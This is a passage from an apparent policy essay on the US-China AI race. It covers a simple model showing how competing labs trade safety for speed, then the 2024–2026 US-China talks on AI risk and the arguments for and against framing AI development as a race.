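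The leader is sure to win once it has cut safety to 0.6, which carries a 40 percent risk of disaster. To beat it, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, and losing is already worth 0.3 to it. If both teams had agreed on full safety, the leader would still have won, but its result would have been worth 1 instead of 0.6, and the follower's 0.5 instead of 0.3.

When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, raising e to 1 cuts safety to 0.3 and raises the risk of disaster to 70 percent. With an e of 0.3 or less, the leader keeps full safety. The table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible capabilities when μ is 2.

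| Number of teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer together. More surprisingly, information can also increase the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win, so it has more reason to gamble than a team that doesn't know where it stands. Public leaderboards give laboratories roughly this kind of information. The risk falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more to the result than cutting corners.

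Talk of an existential struggle with China could make AI laboratories see a Chinese victory as a worse outcome than they do now. If the head of a laboratory comes to believe that it would be as bad as human extinction, almost any risk with the laboratory's own AI looks acceptable. The model behind this argument is crude, since some safety work also makes AI more useful and not every accident would be a catastrophe. But it shows how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

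The result depends on the first team to finish taking the prize. If the runner-up can catch up within months and enjoy most of the benefits, losing matters much less. In the example, a follower that expected to keep 80 percent of the value of winning would behave as if e were 0.2, and the leader could choose full safety. But teams act on their beliefs, so if they wrongly think the first to finish takes the prize, they will still cut safety as in the model.

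A contest without an end could still be dangerous, because companies might cut a few corners with every release, but it would give them more chances to cooperate. A company that breaks an agreement this year can expect its rivals to retaliate next year, a threat that is useless if one victory settles the contest.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators took over much of the coordination, so Fudan University expected the talks to lean towards export controls. The two sides discussed AI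 during trade consultations that September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The official texts on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough but noted that analysts valued the new working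 groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). AsiaOne, citing Treasury Secretary Bessent, reported an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. Xinhua's account doesn't mention this agreement, so it is unclear how firmly China has committed itself. On the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

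Race language evidently did not prevent these talks. Only 11 days before he received Xi at the White House, Trump had said that whoever wins AI wins. Before the talks began, Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. In November he said that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union likewise set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed to limit missiles in 1972, in the middle of an open arms race.

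The rivalry probably limited what the United States and China could agree on. They announced no limits on how capable AI may become and no inspections of each other's laboratories. In June, the historian Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that there was little sign of an arms control agreement on AI, and the later summits did not produce one. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw this as a test of the improved relations.

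Chinese state media and commentators presented the American wish for talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). A president will find it harder to offer restraint if the other side takes an offer to talk as weakness. But even if nobody used the word "race", the two governments would have trouble agreeing on limits, because they distrust each other over Taiwan and trade and because it's difficult to check what software a rival is developing.

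### The case for race talk

Race talk has often persuaded Congress to spend money. Within a year of Sputnik, Congress had created NASA and paid for a large expansion of science education. In 2022, amid frequent warnings about China, it approved about $52 billion for the American chip industry with votes from both parties. R. David Edelman, a former Obama adviser, said on the Brookings podcast that the United States does "very, very well" when it has a competitor, although he also thought Americans overused the idea of a race because it is simple.

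This defence works better for public spending than for private investment. AI companies are building data centres because they expect to make money, and many would build them without a Chinese rival. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the race mainly helps these companies win government support. That support may be worthwhile when it pays for something the market neglects, such as better security against spies, but less so when it pays for a data centre that a company would have built anyway.

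Some of the threats are also real. Anthropic warns that powerful AI could help authoritarian governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and alter the balance of power, and that there is little time to prevent this. An official who believes this would find it hard to treat AI like any other export. Attackers can also use Chinese open-weight models to break into a hospital's computers regardless of which country leads in AI, so the hospital has good reason to secure them quickly.

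But this kind of urgency doesn't require a finish line. A hospital can set a deadline for fixing its software, and a laboratory can set one for protecting its models from theft. Congress funded chip factories in 2022 partly to depend less on Taiwan, and anyone can count the factories companies have built since, but there is no similar way to check whether the country has won the AI race.
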